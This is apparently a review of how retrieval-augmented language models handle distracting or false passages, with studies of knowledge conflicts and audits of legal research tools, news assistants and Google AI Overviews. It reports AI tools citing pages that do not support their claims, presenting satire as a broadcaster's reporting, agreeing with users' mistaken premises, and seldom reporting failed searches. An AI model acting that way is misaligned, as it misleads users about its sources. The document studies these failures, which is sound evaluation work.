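Some distractors are much more misleading than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score a passage by giving it to a model with the question and telling the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. For an irrelevant passage $p$ and a question $q$, the score is

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

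A score near 1 means the model almost certainly answers from a passage that can't support an answer. The score takes little computation because it needs only the probability of one response. A model might also answer from parametric knowledge, which would raise the score of every passage for that question. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A planted passage describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The 3-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the prompt also contained the gold passage.

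Amiraz and colleagues call passages with a score above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones. On Natural Questions, seven models answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 6 to 11. Some of the distractors came from a search, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others to mislead the models.

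The models ranked passages similarly, and the researchers conclude that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. However, the scores can differ widely between models. The passage about the misconception scored 1.00 for the small Falcon model and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Llama still lost 6 points to hard distractors, but it may encounter fewer of them, because each model's own scores determine which passages are hard.

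Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results scored higher than those further down, and a reranker raised the scores of the irrelevant passages in the top five. An irrelevant passage ranks high because it looks relevant to the retriever, and what makes it look relevant can also mislead the reader. A weak retriever's mistakes are more often obviously off-topic.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that embedding retrievers returned at least one hard distractor in the top ten results for more than 60% of questions. They conclude that these distractors lower accuracy on that share of questions, but the figure is a count of how often distractors appeared, not how often they changed an answer.

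Their results also show that the stronger retriever still improved accuracy, because finding more of the right passages outweighed the harm from more convincing wrong ones. With five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51% of questions correctly with BM25 alone and 59% when a reranker was added. With embeddings, it answered 68% correctly without a reranker and 69% with one.

Distractors still cause errors in newer models that reason before they answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash at high reasoning effort on facts that change over time. It tried reranking the documents by relevance and date, filtering out unreliable ones, and comparing the answers, dates and sources extracted from each document. None of these methods made the models as accurate as they were with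 only the gold documents.

### Unrelated text and the position of the evidence

Early work suggested that even plainly irrelevant text could confuse a model. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) did not use a retriever but added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, such as the age of a character's father. Of the problems a model originally solved, it solved at most 18% under every variation of the added sentence, a strict test because one failure on any variation counts against the problem. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on a similar benchmark, also without a retriever, although training on problems with strong distractors reduced it.

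*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random documents to the search results raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result and traced most of the gain to the test settings. The original test asked for answers of at most five tokens, offered a "no answer" response and cut the output off after 15 tokens. Under these settings, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with only the gold document (the one containing the answer) and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. With the gold document alone, it mostly wrote fill-in-the-blank lines instead of an answer.

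Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, removed the length instruction and the "no answer" option, and allowed answers of up to 100 tokens. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with only the gold document and 85.1% with 14 random documents added. Across five models, the random documents lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt, Qwen 2.5 gained about 2 points from the random documents, so they can still help, but the benefit is small and depends on the prompt's wording.

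In the original settings, adding one distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%, even with the gold document nearest the question. The researchers repeated only the random-document test with the improved settings, so the old prompt may also have made distractors look more harmful than they are.

The position of the evidence used to affect accuracy a lot. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% when the document was in the middle, and in the worst cases it fell below the 56.1% the model scored with no documents.

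In more recent tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, position had a much smaller effect. When they moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy varied only between 79.0% and 82.7%. With ordinary search results, no arrangement of the passages did significantly better than a random order. A favoured position makes relevant passages and hard distractors alike more influential, and good retrievers put both near the top. These tests used at most ten passages, so position may still matter in longer prompts. It also clearly mattered in *MISLEADQA*, where the two passages contradicted each other.

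### Following false passages and ignoring correct ones

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep a wrong answer from memory when the text in front of it is correct. This was the main worry in 2021. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a gold passage with another name of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They then counted how often the reader still gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often it gave the substitute ($p_s$), and calculated a memorisation ratio:

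$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

The study used only questions that the reader model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Given an altered passage, a model trained on Natural Questions repeated its original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. This rate rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

The readers' training seems to explain much of this. The main reader in these tests was trained on a single retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the answer, so training favoured answering from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that readers paired with high-recall retrievers mostly relied on the passages, although memorisation rates were still 2% to 15% when every evidence passage had been altered.

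By 2024, following false text had become the more common error. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. They supplied either the correct document or one with an altered answer. The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a false document | Kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document |
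|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

Other results suggest that current readers seldom ignore correct text. The six models in *MISLEADQA* chose the right answer 98.7% of the time when given only the gold passage, including on questions they couldn't answer without it. Leung and colleagues rarely found a reader using parametric knowledge instead of the retrieved text.

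When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the prompt, GPT-4o followed the false document 38% of the time, compared with 58% in a matching run with one document. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 29% to 24%, and it also followed the correct document less often, down from 90% to 78%.

### Why one setting can't remove both errors

Suppose that a passage contradicts the model's memory and exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be the share of such conflicts in which the passage is wrong, and let $f$ be the probability that the reader follows the passage. If $f$ is the same in every case, the error rate is

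$$q\,f+(1-q)(1-f)$$

If passages are wrong in 10% of conflicts, a reader that always follows them is wrong in 10% of conflicts, one that never follows them in 90%, and one that follows half of them in 50%. Following a fixed fraction $f$ of passages can't eliminate both the errors from following wrong passages and the errors from rejecting correct ones. To do better than always following the text, the reader has to tell which passages are wrong.

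Models sometimes reject retrieved text that is wrong. In one *ClashEval* question, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, then accepted 30 mg from the correct document. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but it rejected 300 mg and went back to 20 mg. In general, models were less likely to follow a document when its answer was further from their own, or when they had been more confident in their own answer. Small errors are therefore the hardest for models to catch, and they can still be dangerous in a drug dose.

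Wu and colleagues tried to improve this judgment by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. They ranked each confidence value against others of the same kind (with or without a document) and used the answer whose confidence ranked higher. By their figures, this cut the share of false documents that GPT-4o followed from 61% to about 21%, but raised the share of correct documents it ignored from 4% to about 17%. The correction therefore reduces errors only if the document is wrong in at least a quarter of the conflicts for GPT-4o, or about half for Llama 3. Many document collections are probably more reliable than that.

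Whether following a false passage is an error also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a contract or a company policy says wants the document's answer, even if its terms are unusual. Someone who asks for the news wants the model to accept text that contradicts its older training data. Longpre and colleagues counted following an altered passage as a success, while Wu and colleagues counted it as a failure.

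In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested both kinds of request with the same questions and passages. The strict instruction was to answer from the passage. The truth-seeking instruction warned that the passage might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. On a set of well-known facts called CounterFact, Qwen3-32B answered 84.6% of questions correctly with no passage. With a false passage and the strict instruction, it gave the passage's answer 99.0% of the time, as instructed. The warning in the truth-seeking instruction did little, and the model gave the correct answer only 10.0% of the time.

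Ignoring all passages would not solve the problem. On SQuAD, where the passages were correct, the same model's accuracy was 90.4% with them and 32.4% without them.

Jin and colleagues therefore adjust the model's output as it writes. For each possible next token $v$, their method compares the probability under a prompt to follow the passage, $p_{\text{ctx}}$, with the probability when the model has no passage, $p_{\text{mem}}$:

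$$p_{\text{final}}(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\text{mem}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{user}}$ is the probability under the user's original prompt. A positive $\lambda$ moves the answer towards the passage and a negative one moves it towards memory. The method sets $\lambda$ at each step based on the user's instruction, how strongly the passage and memory disagree, and how reliable each seems. When the model strongly favours the remembered answer, a separate rule uses that answer outright.

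When the passages were false, the truth-seeking instruction cut the share of answers that followed them from 57.9% to 22.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 25.8% to 58.3%. When the passages were correct, the five models lost an average of 2 to 5 points. These figures imply that the instruction raises overall accuracy if at least roughly 5% to 15% of questions come with a false passage, depending on the model. That estimate is favourable because the false passages were mostly about facts the models knew, whereas on an obscure subject a model has no correct answer of its own to use instead.

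At stronger settings, the method helped more against false passages but reduced accuracy more when the passages were correct. Using it also requires knowing which kind of answer the user wants, which ordinary questions often don't make clear.

### Training readers on bad passages

Developers can also train a reader to cope with misleading text. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on two tasks: labeling each passage as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or false, and giving the correct answer even though some or all of the passages are bad. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.2's answers that exactly matched the correct answer, with five passages per question.

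| Passages supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Each replaced by a false one with 40% probability | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| All replaced by distractors | 16.9 | 31.1 |
| All replaced by unrelated text | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| All replaced by false passages | 9.0 | 33.8 |

The untrained model scored 26.5 with no passages, so unrelated text removed almost three quarters of its correct answers. Random documents had only a small effect in the tests by Mazuryk and colleagues, but those prompts also contained the gold document. Unrelated text seems to do much more harm when the prompt contains no good evidence, at least to a small model.

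After training, the model did better with five false passages than it had originally done with none. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar questions rather than from resistance to false text. Tu and colleagues don't report how the trained model performs without passages, which would help separate the two. Training the model to answer from bad passages and training it to label them both helped when every passage was false. A model trained without the labeling task scored 30.3, and one trained to label bad passages but to answer only from ordinary search results scored 22.7.

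Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, using the most distracting passages they could find or generate. The trained model then correctly answered 32.0% of Natural Questions prompts that had no relevant passage, compared with 12.8% before training and about 20% after training on ordinary search results. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 59.8%, slightly below the 62% to 63% reached by training on ordinary search results.

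Both methods reward a model for answering from memory when the passages don't help, whereas abstention training teaches it to decline. A developer who wants as many correct answers as possible might prefer the first two methods, but one who promises users that every answer has a source would have to count many of the correct answers from memory as failures.

### Evidence from inside the models

Before a model writes a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured how added text changed the logit of the correct answer. Irrelevant or random text lowered that logit slightly in every model tested except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

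Related text could help even when it didn't contain the answer. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the untuned Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, the model favoured "Spanish". A distractor can therefore make it clearer what kind of answer is required, but it may also supply a wrong one, such as "Russian".

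Tu and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In one example, the untrained model concentrated on "Toronto", the wrong answer in a false passage, while the trained model spread its attention more evenly over the text. This is consistent with the trained model copying less from the passage, but they show only one example for each type of bad passage. Attention weights also don't establish what caused an answer. A stronger test would be to reduce the untrained model's attention to "Toronto" and check whether its answer changed.

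## Audits of deployed search and research tools

Unlike researchers who plant passages in a prompt, auditors of commercial products usually don't know what text the model received. They type in questions as a customer would, score the answers and check whatever sources the product lists. Audits therefore measure how often a product gives wrong answers but offer only indirect evidence about which stage failed.

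### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised its Lexis+ AI tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in the spring of 2024 in *Hallucination-Free?*, which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two search cases and statutes.

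The researchers registered their 202 questions before testing, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined or gave no citation for its key statements, and as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. A fourth person relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4%.

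| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated answers with poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| With an inapplicable legal source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| With a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| With agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it often gave no usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as for Westlaw and more than twice the share for Lexis+ AI.

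GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, as LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped. It is hard to tell how much, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it guess more.

To find likely causes of wrong answers, the researchers compared each answer with the list of retrieved documents that the tool displays. This gave them more evidence than was available to the language-model judge in Kim and Lee's study of Korean legal questions, where the judge was not given the retrieved documents. But the tools don't show which passages reached the model, and one wrong answer could have several causes.

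Poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations at similar rates in all three tools, on 8% of the 202 questions for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. The table suggests a larger difference because its percentages are shares of very different totals. Reasoning errors contributed on 5%, 20% and 8% of questions respectively, so they account for almost all of Westlaw's additional hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to include a false statement. The retrieval figures are underestimates, because a failed search that ended in a refusal counts as incomplete, not as a hallucination.

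Some of the retrieval failures happened because the tools matched words in the question instead of the legal issue. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved pages about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

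Other errors occurred when a tool retrieved the right document but misstated its contents. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited describes an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. For several other court cases, the tool reported the opposite of what the court ruled.

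Lexis+ AI also made an entity error when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. It should have answered that it found no such judge, much as an entity linker should return no entry when nothing matches. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the embedding search matched the plaintiff's name, Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short opinion. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a real document.

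LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the tests and restated its promise as "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted it after the first results appeared. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it tested older versions. Magesh and colleagues also made the questions challenging on purpose, and they don't present their rates as an estimate of how often the tools answer lawyers' everyday questions wrongly.

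### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger audit of general assistants. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not chosen for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

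They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. In 31% of the answers, there were significant problems with sourcing. For example, the cited page didn't support the claim, or the assistant gave no source. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%, and 14% lacked necessary context. Some answers had more than one kind of problem.

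The last two columns of the table come from the counts in the report's appendix. They cover factual errors other than misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing problem | Factual error | Share of factual errors that misreported the broadcaster's own content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 45% |
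| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 75% |

Bad sourcing and wrong answers are different problems. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, although it did worst on quotations. Excluding Gemini would lower the headline figure from 45% to about 34%.

The last column comes closest to separating reading errors from retrieval errors. In 62% of the answers with a significant factual error, the assistant cited the broadcaster's content and reproduced it inaccurately. If the assistants did read the pages they cited, most of these answers contained a reading error. But Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to a page, so it may not have retrieved one. The journalists may also have counted answers that correctly repeated an outdated article.

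Two features of the test could have shifted the results. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. Ordinary users seldom add such a request, and it may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster wrongly. On the other hand, many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers based on less evidence than the test answers were.

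Outdated information was one of the most common problems, and it had different causes. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, so the error began with retrieving or ranking an old page. Copilot also told the Dutch broadcaster, in a single answer, that Pope Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. It cited the same Wikipedia page for both statements, so it apparently had the evidence but failed to conclude that Francis was no longer pope.

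The rate of significant problems depended heavily on the type of question. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar audit six months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits. Some of that improvement may have come about because the organisers of the second audit had to choose questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories.

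### How a comedy segment became a news source

On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer relied on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical segment that jokes about the gesture. Gemini presented the jokes, including a crude one about Musk's right arm, as information from Radio France and never mentioned that the segment was comedy. It also added words to one of the quotations. The Radio France journalist who rated the answer objected that it spread false information in the station's name.

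The first mistake was probably in the search. The segment matched the topic and the requested broadcaster but was a poor source for a serious question. The model then failed to recognise the satire, or ignored it. The link for the segment also led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

A user who followed that link might conclude that Gemini had found the *Telegraph* video and invented the quotations. Radio France could trace the quotations because it had the transcript of its own programme. When the EBU published the report in October, the free version of Gemini still used Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

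### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows above its ordinary search results. The AI startup Oumi tested them at the request of *The New York Times*, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that the summaries were 85% accurate in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% accurate in February 2026 with Gemini 3.

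Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both objections have some merit. The Decoder points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower. Wrong reference answers also matter more as accuracy rises. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to a third of the remaining errors. But Webb (2026) responds in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark.

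In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. If the questions were comparable, search removed about two thirds of the model's errors.

Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. Of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. An unsupported claim may still be true, and it may concern something other than the answer to the question. The cited text supported about half of the claims in the wrong overviews and about two thirds of those in the correct ones, so support is only a weak sign that an answer is right.

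Among correct answers, the share with unsupported claims rose from about 42% to 60% after the switch to Gemini 3. *The New York Times* reported a rise from 37% to 56%, but Webb's figures show that those are percentages of all overviews, including wrong ones. Both comparisons cover only the 158 questions that Oumi could check both times. The change is too large to be chance, but the questions aren't a random sample, because Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific text fragments that it could locate.

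The graders were also language models, with GPT-5 grading correctness and Oumi's own HallOumi++ grading support. Webb reports that a manual check found few errors by HallOumi++, but the check sampled only 25 accurate overviews, and Oumi sells tools for building such models.

Oumi also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, apparently by applying the error rate to all of Google's searches. That estimate is unreliable because the test questions were unusually hard and many searches produce no overview, as The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes. The results also soon became outdated, because Gemini 3 was Google's most capable model only until May 2026, about a month after the article appeared.

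### Inferring the cause from the cited pages

The cause of an error in an AI Overview is hard to identify from outside the system. One Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. It cited a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. An auditor could attribute the error to the search, for not finding a reliable source such as the newspaper report from the day after the opening, or to the model, for choosing the wrong year from Wikipedia.

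Another overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 inductees. This looks like a reading failure, but it would be a retrieval failure if Google passed Gemini only a part of the list without Ma's name. Webb acknowledges that Oumi can't know exactly what text Gemini received, or whether Gemini used uncited sources.

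Even when a product displays its search results, the cause of a wrong answer can be unclear. Asked about bankruptcy deadlines, Lexis+ AI described a case about tax court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the excerpt given to the model lacked the key information or the model failed to use it.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, users see the rule without the citation that could have warned them that the case was overruled.

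Auditors can't easily settle such questions by repeating the search, because AI Overviews can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. With the product's logs, auditors could check which passages the model received each time.

Audits can partly separate search errors from reading errors by asking tools to identify a document. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Fortune (2025), the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. This task leaves little to misread, so most of these errors probably began with a failed search, which the tools seldom reported.
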